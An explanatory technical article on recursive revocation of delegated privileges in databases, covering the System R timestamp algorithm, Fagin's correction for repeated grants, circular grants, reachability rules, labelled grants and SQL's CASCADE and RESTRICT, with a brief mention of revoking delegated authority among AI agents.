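# Recursive Revocation of Delegated Privileges in Databases, Role-Based Models and AI Agents

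## What a revocation has to decide

In computer security, revocation is the withdrawal of a permission. Many systems let people who hold a permission pass it on to others, who may pass it on again, so a withdrawal usually affects more than one person. By the time D loses access to a table, D may have given the same access to E, and E to G. Recursive revocation follows these later grants and removes the ones that are no longer supported by an earlier grant. It can be hard to decide which ones those are. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, worked out an answer for System R, IBM's early relational database, and researchers have been amending or rejecting it ever since.

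### Privileges and the right to pass them on

A *privilege* is permission to perform one kind of action on one object. In a table of employees and their salaries, for example, permission to read the table is one privilege and permission to insert rows is another. The user who creates the table is its *owner* and starts with every privilege on it, while ordinary users start with none. *Privileges*, a manual page for the open-source database PostgreSQL, describes the same starting point, except that superusers can act on any object. To share the table, the owner issues a GRANT command that names a privilege, the table and another user. The user who gives the privilege is the *grantor*, and the user who receives it is the *grantee*.

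If A gives B the read privilege with a plain grant, the database refuses any attempt by B to pass it on. For B to share it, A must add the *grant option*, which is the right to grant the privilege to others. The option is given separately for each privilege, so a user may be able to pass on some privileges but not others. In an example from Griffiths and Wade, A gives B reading and inserting, both with the grant option, and gives X reading with the grant option. B then gives X reading and inserting, without the option. X can now pass on reading but not inserting, and B, who never allowed X to pass on anything, may not know that X can. This is normal when many users grant access. Grantors in System R knew which grants they had made but could not look up what their grantees held from others, so they could not always predict what a revocation would do.

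A *grant graph* shows users as nodes and grants as arrows, starting from the owner. A grant has *support* when its grantor holds the privilege, with grant option, through a chain of grants that leads back to the owner. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) requires every grant to have support at all times and calls a database that meets this requirement consistent. Its model records six facts about each grant: the grantee, the privilege, the table, the time, the grantor, and whether the grant option was included.

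Suppose A lets B pass on the read privilege and B grants it to D. If A later revokes B's privilege, D holds a grant from someone who no longer has the privilege. If B instead revokes D's privilege, the same is true of anyone to whom D has granted it. When the graph is a single chain, everyone below the revoked grant loses their connection to the owner, though whether they should also lose access is a separate question. But the graph is no longer a chain once a second person grants D the same privilege.

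### A graph for comparing the rules

A small example from Bertino and colleagues has this feature and can be used to compare the rival rules. It involves one table, T, and one privilege, "select", which is the SQL name for reading. All eight grants include the grant option. The times only number the events in order, and the first entry represents A's creation of the table, with the system as grantor.

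| Time | Grantor | Grantee | What the grantor held at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | system | A | (A becomes the owner) |
| 20 | A | B | ownership |
| 30 | A | C | ownership |
| 40 | B | D | the grant from A |
| 50 | D | E | the grant from B |
| 60 | C | D | the grant from A |
| 70 | D | F | the grants from B and from C |
| 80 | E | G | the grant from D |

A granted the privilege to B and C, and both granted it to D, the only user with two grantors. D granted it to E and F, and E granted it to G.

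What should happen when B revokes its grant to D?

D still has the privilege from C, which seems a good reason to let D keep reading the table. F's privilege also looks fairly safe, because D already had C's grant when it granted the privilege to F. E is harder to decide. The finished graph has a path to E that avoids B (A to C, C to D, D to E), but that path did not exist when D granted E the privilege at time 50, because C's grant to D came at time 60. People can reasonably disagree about E, depending on whether they care about the present state of the graph or how it came about. G's position depends on E's.

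### The questions a rule must answer

The most visible question is who else loses the privilege, which the literature calls propagation. A rule could let E, F and G keep it, remove it from all three, or remove it only from those whose access has lost its support. Each choice has an obvious drawback in the example. Removing the privilege from everyone below D takes it from F, even though C's grant alone would have allowed D to admit F. If everyone below D keeps it, a user can lose a privilege while the people they admitted still hold it, and somebody then has to take responsibility for those people's grants.

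The system must also decide whether B's revocation should override D's grant from C, a question that later classifications call dominance. Databases have generally not allowed this. Griffiths and Wade describe a case in which A gives X the privileges of reading, inserting and updating, B gives X reading and updating, and A then revokes inserting and updating. X loses only the insert privilege, because B's grant still covers updating. PostgreSQL's *REVOKE*, the manual page for the command in a current version of that database, describes the same result for two grantors. It also warns that a user who loses a privilege may still have it through the built-in group that contains all users. This is frustrating for a revoker who wants to remove someone's access, but the alternative would let B undo a decision that C made on authority that did not come from B. A would have a stronger claim to override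 C, because C's authority came from A.

If a revocation removes all of D's access but the database merely deletes the old grants, anyone who holds the privilege with the grant option can grant it to D again. Bertino and colleagues point out that most databases treat a missing permission as a refusal, but that this does not prevent a later grant, which another user may make by mistake. When several people administer the same table, none of them can be certain of keeping a particular user away from it. The classifications call a revocation resilient if it continues to block the target after a new grant. To provide this, the database must keep a record of the refusal. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, by Cramer and Casini, distinguishes revocation, which removes rights that someone has, from denial, which can also be aimed at someone who has never had them. A resilient revocation has elements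 of both, because it removes existing rights and blocks the effect of later grants.

Who may revoke a grant is a separate issue, known as grant dependency. In System R, in the model of Bertino and colleagues, and in PostgreSQL, only the grantor may revoke it. Even A, who owns the table, cannot directly revoke D's grant to F. A would have to withdraw privileges further up the graph and let the revocation cascade. This rule sensibly protects grantors from interference by one another, but it also means that only one person can directly remove a grant, and that person may have left the organization. Rissanen and Seitz (2008), in *Context Dependent Revocation in Delegated XACML*, chose nearly the opposite rule for XACML, a standard language for writing access policies. Their rule is meant for a group of administrators who share responsibility for some resources. Current administrators can revoke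 any policy they could have issued, no matter who issued it, but former administrators cannot revoke even their own. Under this rule, C could revoke B's grant to D, because C could have made the same grant.

Finally, a revocation rule has to specify when the change takes effect. System R checked a user's permission for a table once in each transaction (a group of commands that the database treats as a unit). If B revoked D's access just after the check, D could keep using the table until the transaction ended. Griffiths and Wade chose this design because they expected access to tables to be frequent and revocation to be rare, so a full check before every action would have used a lot of computing time and been mostly unnecessary.

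AI agents that delegate work to subagents raise the same questions. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) describe how several agents may authorize one shared specialist. When one of them withdraws its delegation, the system must work out who loses authority and who keeps it through another source. Timing is again a question, and *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) separates which agents may continue from whether effects of the old authority can still arrive.

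### Why the reason for a revocation matters

No single set of answers suits every revocation, because people revoke privileges for different reasons, which call for different results. Cramer and Casini contrast an employee who moves to another position in the company with a user who has abused his rights. They think it makes sense to keep the permissions that the employee gave to others, but to delete those that the abusive user gave.

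In the running example, D might manage a payroll team and have given E and F access to the table because they needed it for their work, and E might have given G access for the same reason. D then moves to a different department, and B rightly revokes D's privilege because D no longer has a reason to read salaries. E, F and G still have the same work to do. Bertino and colleagues make this point with a job promotion and list the damage that a recursive revocation would do. The database deletes the grants that the promoted user made, then the grants that those people made, and someone has to issue them all again. Application programs that relied on the deleted grants also stop being valid.

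If D has been copying salary data and selling it, B has little reason to trust D's decision to give E and F access. E and F may be innocent, but B cannot easily tell, so it seems more prudent to remove their access and let them reapply than to leave it in place during an investigation.

The reason for a revocation affects more than propagation. After a job change, B has no reason to object if C still wants D to read the table for another project, or to prevent a new grant next year. After an abuse, B would probably want D shut out despite C's grant, and would want to stop colleagues who haven't heard about the abuse from granting access again. The reason also affects timing, since a departing manager can be allowed to finish a report, while a thief's access has to end immediately. This argument is based on what a sensible administrator would want, not on measurements of how often each situation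 occurs, but it is hard to see how one rule could suit both situations.

A database does not have this information. It holds the grants, their times and the grantors' names, and an ordinary command to revoke D's privilege is the same whether D is a manager or a thief. Ambrossio (2017), in *Non-Monotonic Logics for Access Control*, makes a related complaint that researchers usually justify the different kinds of revocation by different reasons, but define the kinds ad hoc, with no systematic link to those reasons. System R's original model offered only one kind, cascading revocation.

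## The timestamp algorithm of System R and its correction

System R's cascading revocation developed from a simpler design at IBM. In *Views, Authorization, and Locking in a Relational Data Base System*, Chamberlin, Gray and Traiger (1974) gave each user a catalog of the tables they could use. A grant copied an entry into the recipient's catalog, and later changes to the original entry passed down to the copies and to anything derived from them. The grant failed if the recipient already had a table of that name. A second grant of the same table therefore could not simply add another source of access, and revocation only had to follow the branches of a hierarchy downwards.

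Griffiths and Wade, who extended this work, let several people grant the same user the same privilege. They then had to specify what a user with two such grants should lose when one is revoked.

### Revocation as a change to history

Their answer is that the system should treat a revoked grant as if it "had never occurred". To state this exactly, take one privilege on one table and list every grant of it in time order as G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ. If someone revokes Gᵢ, the authorization records must end in the state that would follow from this shorter list:

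G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁, Gᵢ₊₁, …, Gₙ

One way to find that state is to replay the history, starting with only the owner holding the privilege and going through the list without Gᵢ. Each grant succeeds or fails depending on what its grantor holds at that point.

Suppose A owns a table and grants X all rights on it with the grant option. X grants them to Y, and A then revokes X's rights. The replay contains only X's grant to Y, which fails because X has no rights to grant, so Y must lose access too. The cascade therefore follows from the definition.

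The privileges a user receives also depend on the order of the grants. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Griffith-Wade Scheme* give an example in which A grants B the read and insert privileges with the grant option, and B then tries to grant X read and delete. X receives only read, because B has no delete privilege to pass on. If B issues its command before A does, X receives nothing.

This example also shows that when a grant command includes privileges the grantor cannot pass on, System R grants the rest instead of rejecting the whole command. Griffiths and Wade chose this behavior because of their definition of revocation. If the system rejected such commands, removing one privilege from the history could make a command that covered three privileges fail in the replay. The grantee would then lose the other two, even though the grantor could still pass them on.

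The definition is precise, but it suits a grant that B should never have made better than it suits D's job change.

### What the catalog has to record

System R keeps its authorizations in a table called SYSAUTH. If nobody could ever revoke anything, this table could be quite small. Each user would need at most two rows for each table, one for privileges that the user can pass on and one for privileges that the user cannot, with a yes or no for each privilege. (A companion table, SYSCOLAUTH, lists the individual columns when a user may update only some of them.)

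To support revocation, the system must also record who granted each privilege. If A and B have both given X the read privilege, a single "yes" is not enough to determine whether X should keep it after A revokes. The system also needs the grantor's name to ensure that people revoke only their own grants. SYSAUTH therefore has up to two rows for each combination of grantee, table and grantor.

The system needs times because the order of grants can determine who keeps a privilege after a revocation. Suppose X received the delete privilege from B and from C, and passed it on to Y. A replay without B's grant leaves Y with the privilege only if C's grant came before X's grant to Y. The arrows in the grant graph are the same in either case, so no procedure that uses only the arrows can satisfy the definition.

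System R replaces each "yes" with a timestamp and each "no" with zero. The timestamp can be the actual time or a counter value, as long as it always increases and no two GRANT commands share a value. Privileges given in the same command have the same timestamp.

Griffiths and Wade introduce the timestamps a little differently, as a way to handle circular grants without tracing the whole graph. They say a user should keep a privilege if some path back to the table's creator avoids the revoker. This does not quite match their formal definition, because it ignores the order of the grants. When C's grant to X comes last, Y has a path back to the creator through C that avoids B, but the replay still takes the privilege from Y. Their procedure follows the formal definition.

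### The REVOKE procedure

The procedure deals with one privilege on one table at a time. When a grantor revokes the privilege from a grantee, the system does the following:

1. It sets the timestamp of that grant to zero, which deletes the grant.
2. It looks at the grantee's remaining grants of the privilege that include the grant option, and finds the earliest timestamp among them. If there are none, it uses the current time.
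3. It finds every grant of the privilege that the grantee made before the time from step 2.
4. It runs the whole procedure again on each of these grants, with the original grantee now in the position of grantor.

The earliest timestamp is enough for step 2, because any grant the grantee made after that time had support when the grantee made it. If no source remains, the cutoff is the current time, which is later than all of the grantee's grants. Each run of the procedure reads only the grants one user has received or made, so the system never has to trace a path back to the owner.

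Griffiths and Wade work through a case in which A, B and C give X various privileges on an employee table, and X passes three of them on to Y. All of X's privileges include the grant option. SYSAUTH then contains these rows:

| User | Grantor | READ | INSERT | DELETE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| X | B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Y | X | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| X | C | 30 | 0 | 30 |

At time 35, B revokes everything it gave to X, and the system deletes the row for B's grants. X still has READ from times 15 and 30, INSERT from time 15, and DELETE from time 30. The earliest remaining time is therefore 15 for READ and INSERT and 30 for DELETE. X granted all three privileges to Y at time 25. The READ and INSERT grants survive because X had already received those privileges from A. The system revokes the DELETE grant because X's only remaining source for DELETE is C's grant, which came after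 X's grant to Y.

It is a little odd that Y has lost DELETE, since X, who granted it, still holds it with the grant option and may still want Y to have it. X could grant it again at time 36 with one command, but would first have to notice the loss, and the procedure has no step that informs X.

In the running graph from the previous section, B revokes its grant to D, say at time 90. The procedure runs three times:

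| Grant deleted | Grantee's earliest remaining source | Grants that go next | Grants that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to D (40) | 60, from C | D to E (50) | D to F (70) |
| D to E (50) | none, so 90 | E to G (80) | none |
| E to G (80) | none, so 90 | none | none |

E and G lose the privilege, while D and F keep it. D can immediately grant it to E again because of C's grant, but G does not regain it until E also makes a new grant.

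Bertino and colleagues reach the same result with a definition instead of a procedure. In their model, each grant in a chain from the owner must be later than the one before it. A cascading revocation removes the chosen grant and every grant whose chains all pass through it. The path to E through C is out of order, so it does not count as a chain. F has two chains, one through B and one through C, and loses only the one through B.

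If C revoked D's privilege instead of B, nobody below D would lose access, because D's remaining source would be B's grant from time 40 and D made both of its own grants after that. B and C gave D the same privilege on the same authority from A, yet a revocation by B removes the access of two people below D. The only relevant difference is that B made its grant first. Griffiths and Wade concede that this dependence on timing is unattractive and offer labelled grants to users who want more control.

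### Repeated grants

SYSAUTH stores only one timestamp when the same grantor gives the same user the same privilege twice on the same terms. Griffiths and Wade keep the earlier timestamp because the later one could cause a future revocation to remove legitimate grants that the user made between the two grants. Their concern is justified, but Ronald Fagin showed in 1978 that their solution is also incorrect.

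A small graph with a new set of users illustrates the problem. O owns the table, and every grant includes the grant option.

| Time | Grantor | Grantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | O | A |
| 20 | O | C |
| 30 | A | B |
| 40 | B | X |
| 50 | C | B |
| 60 | B | X (again) |

At time 70, A revokes its grant to B. By definition, the correct result is the one obtained by replaying the grants without A's grant at time 30. In that replay, B does not yet hold the privilege at time 40, so its first grant to X fails. B receives the privilege from C at time 50, so its second grant to X at time 60 succeeds, and X should keep the privilege.

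SYSAUTH records only time 40 for B's grant to X, and B's earliest remaining source is C's grant from time 50. Since 40 is less than 50, the original procedure deletes X's grant. B held a valid privilege at time 60 and granted it to X again then, but the system kept no record of this.

A careful grantor has good reason to grant the same privilege twice. Once C has given B the privilege, B might repeat the grant to X so that X's access no longer depends on A. In the original System R, the repeated grant has no effect. B could obtain a new timestamp by revoking X's privilege and granting it again, but the revocation would cascade to anyone to whom X had granted it. In the running graph, if D repeated its grant to E at time 65, after receiving C's grant, E would likewise still lose access when B revoked.

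Keeping only the later timestamp would fix this case but break others. Suppose O also gives X the privilege directly at time 35, and X gives it to Y at time 45. The catalog shows only time 60 for B's grant to X. If O later revokes its direct grant to X, and A does not revoke B's privilege, X's earliest remaining grant appears to date from time 60. The procedure then removes Y's privilege, because X granted it at time 45. But B had already given X the privilege at time 40, so Y should have kept it.

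A single timestamp for B's grant to X cannot always give the correct result, because the system uses it in two comparisons. The system compares it with the timestamps of the grants that B received, and a later time makes B's grant more likely to survive. It also compares it with the timestamps of the grants that X made, where an earlier time protects more of X's grants.

Storing only the first and last times would not be enough either. For example, B could add to the six grants in the table by repeating its grant to X at time 55, and X could then give Y access at time 57. When A revokes, B's grant from time 40 loses its support. The one from time 60 survives, but it came too late to support Y's access. Only the grant from time 55 can support that access, and a system that stored just the first and last times would have discarded it.

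Fagin solved this by keeping repeated grants. He allowed any number of arrows of each type (with or without the grant option) from one user to another, each with its own timestamp, where the original algorithm allowed at most one. In the example, A's revocation deletes the arrow from B to X dated 40 but leaves the one dated 60, so X keeps the privilege, as the definition requires. Bertino and colleagues likewise allow a grantor to give the same user the same privilege several times.

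According to Purdue University, a user can make the same grant many times and undo all the repeats with one REVOKE statement. If B explicitly revokes X's privilege, this deletes both grants. But the recursive step must delete only grants made before the cutoff, since otherwise A's revocation would also remove the grant from time 60.

The extra records need not take up much space. A repeated grant can matter only if the grantor has received the privilege again since the previous grant. Suppose B grants X the privilege at times 40 and 45 and receives nothing in between. Any revocation then removes both grants or neither, and the grant from time 40 supports every grant by X that the one from time 45 could support, so a system could safely discard the later one.

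Fagin also proved that his modified mechanism is correct, in what he described as a strong sense. Keeping every grant makes the procedure agree with the replay. In the replay, a grant succeeds if its grantor is the owner or received the privilege with the grant option through an earlier grant that succeeded. After the procedure has finished, a grant remains under the same condition, except that the earlier grant must be one that remains. Both conditions depend only on earlier grants, so they agree on the first grant in the list, therefore on the second, and so on to the end.

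This argument works only if the catalog contains every grant that could succeed in the replay, and the original catalog omits repeated grants. Omitting a grant can remove support from other grants but can never add any, so the error is always over-revocation. Fagin likewise noted that the original system might stop someone from using or granting a privilege that they should have. This is safer for security than failing to revoke a privilege, but it can wrongly lock users out.

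Fagin's correction makes the algorithm match the definition, but the definition may still be a poor policy. In the running graph, E loses access if D does not repeat its grant, even though D still has the privilege and is free to share it.

### Views built on a revoked table

A revocation in System R can also delete views. A view is a virtual table that the database computes from a stored query, such as the names and salaries of everyone in the toy department. The owner of a table can share part of it by letting someone read a view instead of the table itself. The system runs the stored query with the authority of the person who defined the view. If D lost the right to read T but kept a view of it, D could still read the same data through the view.

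To prevent this, System R treats the definition of a view much like a grant. The definer receives only those privileges on the view that they hold on every table beneath it, and can pass on a privilege only if they could pass it on for all of those tables. SYSAUTH records these privileges with the time the definer created the view. After a revocation, the system replays the history in the same sense as before and drops any view that the definer could not have created.

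In the running graph, suppose D defined a view of T at time 55. The system drops the view when B revokes, because D's only remaining source dates from time 60. A view that D defined at time 65 would remain. If a user loses only some of their privileges on a table, for example the right to update it but not the right to read it, the system keeps the user's view and recalculates what the user may do with it. Griffiths and Wade call this reauthorizing the view.

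They show how the cascade spreads with a simplified system in which each user has either all privileges on a table or none, and gets them from only one source. Another catalog table, SYSUSAGE, records which user built which view on which table. The REVOKE procedure deletes a grant, calls itself for each grant that the grantee made, and calls a second procedure, DROP, for each view that the grantee built on the table. DROP deletes the view's definition, calls REVOKE for each grant of the view, and calls itself for each view built on top of it. Chamberlin and colleagues had already used a similar rule, under which destroying a view invalidated all views derived from it.

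The cascade can therefore reach people who never had any privilege on the original table. For example, D might have used the view from time 55 to share salary totals with a colleague, H, who then built a monthly summary view on top of it. B's revocation deletes both views. This is harder to repair than a lost grant because the stored queries are deleted too. Even if B grants D the privilege again, D and H still have to redefine their views.

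## Cycles and several independent grantors

System R's cascade can remove a great deal of access. Griffiths and Wade reject a rule that would limit the cascade by stopping it at any user who still has another grant of the same privilege, because the rule fails when users grant a privilege in a circle. In the running graph, this rule would stop B's revocation at D, who still has C's grant, and E and G could still read the table.

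### Users who keep each other authorized

Suppose A owns a table and grants X a privilege at time 5. X grants it to Y at time 10, Y grants it back to X at time 15, and X grants it to Z at time 20, all with the grant option. A then revokes X's privilege. X still has a grant from Y, so under the simple rule the cascade stops and X's own grants remain. These include the grant to Y, without which Y could not have granted the privilege back to X. X and Y now hold the privilege only through each other, Z holds it through X, and no chain of grants connects any of them to A. A can do nothing more short of deleting the table, because grantors can revoke only their own grants and A has none left.

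X and Y might do this deliberately, and Griffiths and Wade speak of collusion. A longer cycle could easily arise by accident. If Y had granted the privilege to W, and W had granted it to X, W might not have known that X already had it.

A database could refuse any grant that completes a cycle, but some of these grants are useful. If A later grants the privilege to Y directly, Y's grant to X can become a genuine second source for X. It seems better to allow cycles and make sure that revocation handles them.

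System R's REVOKE procedure does this in three passes:

| Pass | Grant deleted | Grantee's earliest remaining source | Grants that go next | Grants that stay for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to X (5) | 15, from Y | X to Y (10) | X to Z (20) |
| 2 | X to Y (10) | none | Y to X (15) | none |
| 3 | Y to X (15) | none | X to Z (20) | none |

X's grant to Z survives the first pass because it came after Y's grant to X. The second pass removes Y's grant to X because Y has no other source. X then has no remaining source, so the third pass removes its grant to Z. The exact times don't matter as long as the grants come in this order.

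An implementation must ignore grants already deleted. Otherwise, the third pass could find X's old grant to Y, now with a timestamp of zero, and go through the cycle again. The published procedure explicitly includes this check where it reads the grants a user has received, but not where it reads the grants a user has made.

The same reasoning works for a circle of any size. Under System R's rule, a grant survives only if its grantor has an earlier remaining grant of the privilege. If the grants g₁, g₂, …, gₖ supported one another in a circle, their times would have to satisfy

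t(g₁) < t(g₂) < … < t(gₖ) < t(g₁)

which is impossible. The earliest grant in the circle therefore needs support from outside it, and if there is none, that grant goes and the others follow. Bertino and colleagues say that their model needs timestamps to prevent cycles. Timestamps do prevent them, but so does a rule that ignores time altogether.

### Timestamps or reachability

Harvey Mudd College's lecture slides *SQL Authorization* teach such a rule. The system deletes the arrow for the revoked grant, checks who still has a path from the owner, and removes the privilege from everyone else. Under this *reachability rule*, a grant survives if any chain from the owner still reaches its grantor, whatever the order of the grants. System R's *timestamp rule* also requires the grantor to have received the privilege before making the grant.

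The reachability rule handles cycles because the search starts from the owner. In the example above, A's only arrow went to X. Once that arrow is removed, the search cannot go beyond A, however many grants X and Y have made to each other. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University also note that checking for a path from the owner handles cycles.

Every grant in the chain except the last must include the grant option. In an example from Harvey Mudd College, A grants B a privilege with the option, B grants it to C with the option, and A also grants it to C without the option. When A revokes B's privilege, C keeps the privilege through A's direct grant but can no longer pass it on. The diagram produces this result by using separate nodes for holding a privilege with and without the grant option. The outcome would be the same if C had earlier granted the privilege back to B.

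The reachability rule is easy to confuse with the simple rule that fails. Purdue University's *Database Security* describes variations on System R that ignore timestamps to avoid cascades. As worded, they keep a user's grants as long as that user has any other grant of the privilege. An implementer who followed this wording literally would create a security hole, because X and Y could keep each other authorized. The wording does no harm in the slides' example, because the graph has no cycles and tracing back from any remaining grant must eventually lead to the owner. In that example, the timestamp rule leaves four of seven grants and the version without timestamps leaves six.

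In the running graph, the timestamp and reachability rules agree about some revocations and disagree about others:

| Revocation | Who loses the privilege under the timestamp rule | Who loses it under the reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| B revokes its grant to D | E, G | nobody |
| C revokes its grant to D | nobody | nobody |
| A revokes its grant to B | B, E, G | B |
| A revokes its grant to C | C | C |
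| D revokes its grant to E | E, G | E, G |

The reachability rule never removes more grants than the timestamp rule. Both rules require a chain of grants from the owner, but the timestamp rule also requires the times to increase along the chain.

The timestamp rule protects someone who wants to undo the consequences of a grant. Suppose B granted D the privilege by mistake, and D gave E access at time 50, when D should not have had the privilege. C's grant to D at time 60 was proper, but C had no part in D's decision about E. When B revokes, the timestamp rule removes E's access, and D has to decide again whether E should have it. Under the reachability rule, C's grant retroactively supports D's earlier decision, so E keeps access. If D expected B to revoke, D could exploit this by getting one new grant from anyone with authority, which would protect everyone to whom D had ever given access.

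This protection is limited because D and E can repeat their grants. The timestamp rule also does not affect F, even if D was dishonest from the start.

The reachability rule protects people who are using the privilege. E and G cannot control, and may not know, whether B or C acted first. D still has the right to share the table and has not withdrawn E's access. For a routine revocation, such as B leaving a project, the timestamp rule mostly creates work for D and E and interrupts work for E and G. The reachability rule seems better there, but the case for the timestamp rule is stronger when the original grant was a mistake.

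A database cannot switch freely between the reachability rule and the timestamp rule. If B revokes under the reachability rule, D's grant to E still dates from time 50, but D's only remaining source dates from time 60. The graph is now inconsistent by Bertino and colleagues' definition. Suppose another user had also granted D the privilege, at time 65, and later revoked it under the timestamp rule. The procedure would delete D's grant to E because it predates D's remaining source, although that revocation had nothing to do with E.

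### Removing a grant or discounting a grantor

A user should keep a privilege after a revocation if they have an independent source for it, but "independent" can mean two things. In the test that Griffiths and Wade describe in prose, it means that a path of grants leads from the user back to the creator without passing through the revoker. This test ignores the order of the grants and gives the wrong answer when the revoker is the creator.

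Suppose O owns the table and grants the privilege to X at time 10 and to Z at time 20, both with the grant option. Z grants it to X at time 30, and O then revokes its own grant to X. Under the prose test, X loses the privilege because every chain of grants starts with O, the revoker. The REVOKE procedure, however, deletes only O's grant to X, so X keeps the privilege through Z's grant. The formal definition gives the same result as the procedure, because in a replay without O's grant to X, Z would still receive the privilege and grant it to X.

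The prose test gives the right answer for the circle of X and Y, but only because A owns the table. It would give the same answer for any revocation by an owner, so it does not distinguish a user with a real second source from one whose only other source is a circle. Counting only the people in the middle of a chain would not fix the test, because O's direct grant to X has nobody in the middle. X would then appear to have an independent source even if that grant were the only one.

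The procedure removes one edge from the graph, deleting a single grant and leaving the revoker's other grants in place. The prose test discounts a whole node, that is, the revoker and every grant the revoker has made. Those grants include the one the procedure deletes, so the prose test always removes at least as much.

Many examples do not show this difference. In one from Purdue University, Bob owns a table and grants the select privilege to Jim and Ann, who both grant it to Tim. When Jim revokes his grant, Tim keeps the privilege through Ann under both tests, because Ann's authority does not come from Jim.

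The two methods can disagree even when the revoker is not the owner. Suppose that, in the running example, D also grants the privilege directly to G at time 90 and later revokes that grant. If the system removes only the edge from D to G, G keeps the privilege through E. If it discounts D as a node, G loses the privilege even though E made its own decision to grant it, because E's authority comes entirely from D.

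Removing only the edge seems the better default. D gave E the right to admit other people, and D can still ask E to remove G, or can revoke E's privilege too. Discounting the node would let any owner override everyone else's grants to a user by revoking one direct grant. Some revokers want that dominance, but a system can offer it as a separate command.

### Labelled grants

An independent grant can prevent a revoker from removing a privilege, even when the system works as intended. Griffiths and Wade describe a case in which A gives X a privilege at time 5, B gives X the same privilege at time 10, and X grants it to Y at time 15. The database does not record whether X passed on A's privilege or B's. If A revokes, Y keeps the privilege because of B's grant. If B had made that grant at time 20, after X's grant to Y, Y would have lost the privilege.

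A cannot see B's grant, so A cannot foresee which will happen. The reachability rule would make the result independent of the order, but A would have even less control, because Y would keep the privilege in both cases.

This may not bother A if A has no interest in Y. But A may have given X the privilege so that X could pass it on to Y. Griffiths and Wade give the examples of a chain of management from A through X to Y, and a pipeline of programs in which Y uses what earlier programs produce. In either case, A would expect Y's access to end when X's does.

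Some capability-based systems already gave revokers this control. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and what the holder may do with it. In David Redell's scheme, as Griffiths and Wade describe it, a user grants a privilege by copying one particular capability. Each copy has exactly one source, so the copies form a tree, and revoking a grant removes the subtree that starts with it.

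Cycles cause no problems in a tree like this. If Y gives X a copy of what X gave Y, the new copy descends from X's original capability and disappears with it. Two grantors cause no problems either, but a recipient who holds a capability from each must choose which one to copy when passing on access. In the running graph, D would hold one capability from B and another from C. D had only B's at time 50, so E's copy must come from that one. E and G therefore lose access when B revokes. Whether F does too depends on which capability D copied at time 70.

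To offer similar control within System R, Griffiths and Wade let a grantor add a label to a GRANT command. When someone revokes a labelled grant to X, the system also revokes every grant that X made with the same label, then repeats this for the people who received those grants. This happens even if X also holds the privilege from another source, unless X has an independent grant with that label. Labelled grants can coexist with ordinary ones.

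Their example adds a label, L1, to the case above. All three grants cover every right on the employee table, and the grants to X include the grant option.

| Time | Grantor | Grantee | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | X | L1 |
| 10 | B | X | none |
| 15 | X | Y | L1 |

When A revokes the L1 grant, the system also deletes X's grant to Y. X keeps all rights on the table through B, but Y has none. If B had also used the label L1, Y would have kept access, because X would still have had an L1 grant from before time 15.

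With this control, people lose access they could otherwise have kept. Suppose B labels its grant to D in the running graph, and D and E use the same label for everything they pass on. B's revocation then removes access from E, F and G. F would have kept the privilege under both the timestamp rule and the reachability rule, and D may still need F to have it. D can avoid this by granting F the privilege twice, once with B's label and once without. The unlabelled grant survives because C's grant supports it, but D has to think of this before B revokes.

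A's control also depends on X. Griffiths and Wade make labels optional and do not require X to reuse A's label when granting the privilege to Y. If X leaves it out, Y has an ordinary grant, which B's grant from time 10 supports. Even if X uses the label, X can give Y a new grant on B's authority as soon as A has revoked the old one. Labels are therefore probably adequate for a pipeline where one person sets up all the grants, but much less so for a chain of managers if A cannot rely on X to cooperate.

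## CASCADE and RESTRICT in the SQL standard and in commercial databases

With labelled grants, the grantor has to decide in advance how far a later revocation should reach. SQL leaves this decision to the person who revokes. Adding CASCADE to a REVOKE command removes the dependent grants along with the chosen one, while adding RESTRICT makes the database refuse the command if any dependent grants exist. The standard requires one of the two words, but database vendors have departed from this rule in many different ways.

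### Abandoned privileges

For each grant, the database keeps a *privilege descriptor*. In the ISO/IEC (1999) edition of the standard, a descriptor contains the grantee, the action, the object, the grantor and whether the grantee can pass the privilege on. Bertino and colleagues record the same facts, plus the time of the grant.

ISO/IEC's *Database Language SQL* (1992) defines the effect of a revocation with a graph whose nodes are descriptors instead of users. An arrow runs from descriptor P to descriptor Q if P could have authorized Q, which requires that P includes the grant option, P's grantee is Q's grantor, and both cover the same action on the same object. An *independent node* has no incoming arrows. For an ordinary table, the independent node is the owner's own privilege, which comes from the system.

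A descriptor is *abandoned* if it depends on others and every path to it from an independent node passes through a descriptor that the command revokes. The standard therefore uses the reachability rule, not the timestamp rule. It also requires the database to discard duplicate descriptors. Discarding them caused errors in System R, but it is harmless here because the reachability rule doesn't compare the times of grants.

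The definition is a reachability rule, so it can handle circular grants between users. But the 1999 edition of the ISO/IEC standard forbids any circular grants of roles, which are named sets of privileges that a user can receive as a unit.

A revocation can also abandon a view, if the view's owner would lose the right to read a table that the view uses. The same applies to some constraints, which are rules about what data a table may contain. Suppose D owns a table of bonuses with a constraint that every employee number in it must also appear in T. D needs the REFERENCES privilege on T to create this constraint. If A revokes that privilege with RESTRICT, the command fails. With CASCADE, the database deletes the constraint but keeps the bonus table, so D can then enter a bonus for an employee who does not exist. The missing constraint could easily go unnoticed for longer than a lost privilege,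 since nobody gets an error message.

A revoker can also write GRANT OPTION FOR, which removes the right to pass on a privilege but not the privilege itself. If D loses its only grant option on T this way, D can still read the table and keeps any view of it, but can no longer share the view. Under RESTRICT, the standard requires an error if any grant D has made still depends on the option. In PostgreSQL, CASCADE deletes those grants. Neither keyword alone lets an administrator stop D from making new grants while preserving the access D has already granted.

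### The running graph under both keywords

The table shows what the standard requires for two revocations in the running graph and for a single chain in which A grants the privilege to B and B grants it to D.

| Revocation | Abandoned grants | With RESTRICT | With CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running graph: B revokes its grant to D | none | Succeeds, and everyone keeps access | Same result |
| Running graph: A revokes its grant to B | B to D | Refused | B loses access, and everyone else keeps it |
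| Single chain: A revokes its grant to B | B to D | Refused | B and D lose access |

In the first case, the keyword makes no difference because C's grant to D supports everything below D.

In the second case, RESTRICT refuses the command even though only B would lose access, since D still has C's grant. RESTRICT refuses any revocation that would leave another grant without support, even if that grant's recipient has the same privilege from another source. A refusal therefore does not show that anyone other than the target of the revocation would have lost access.

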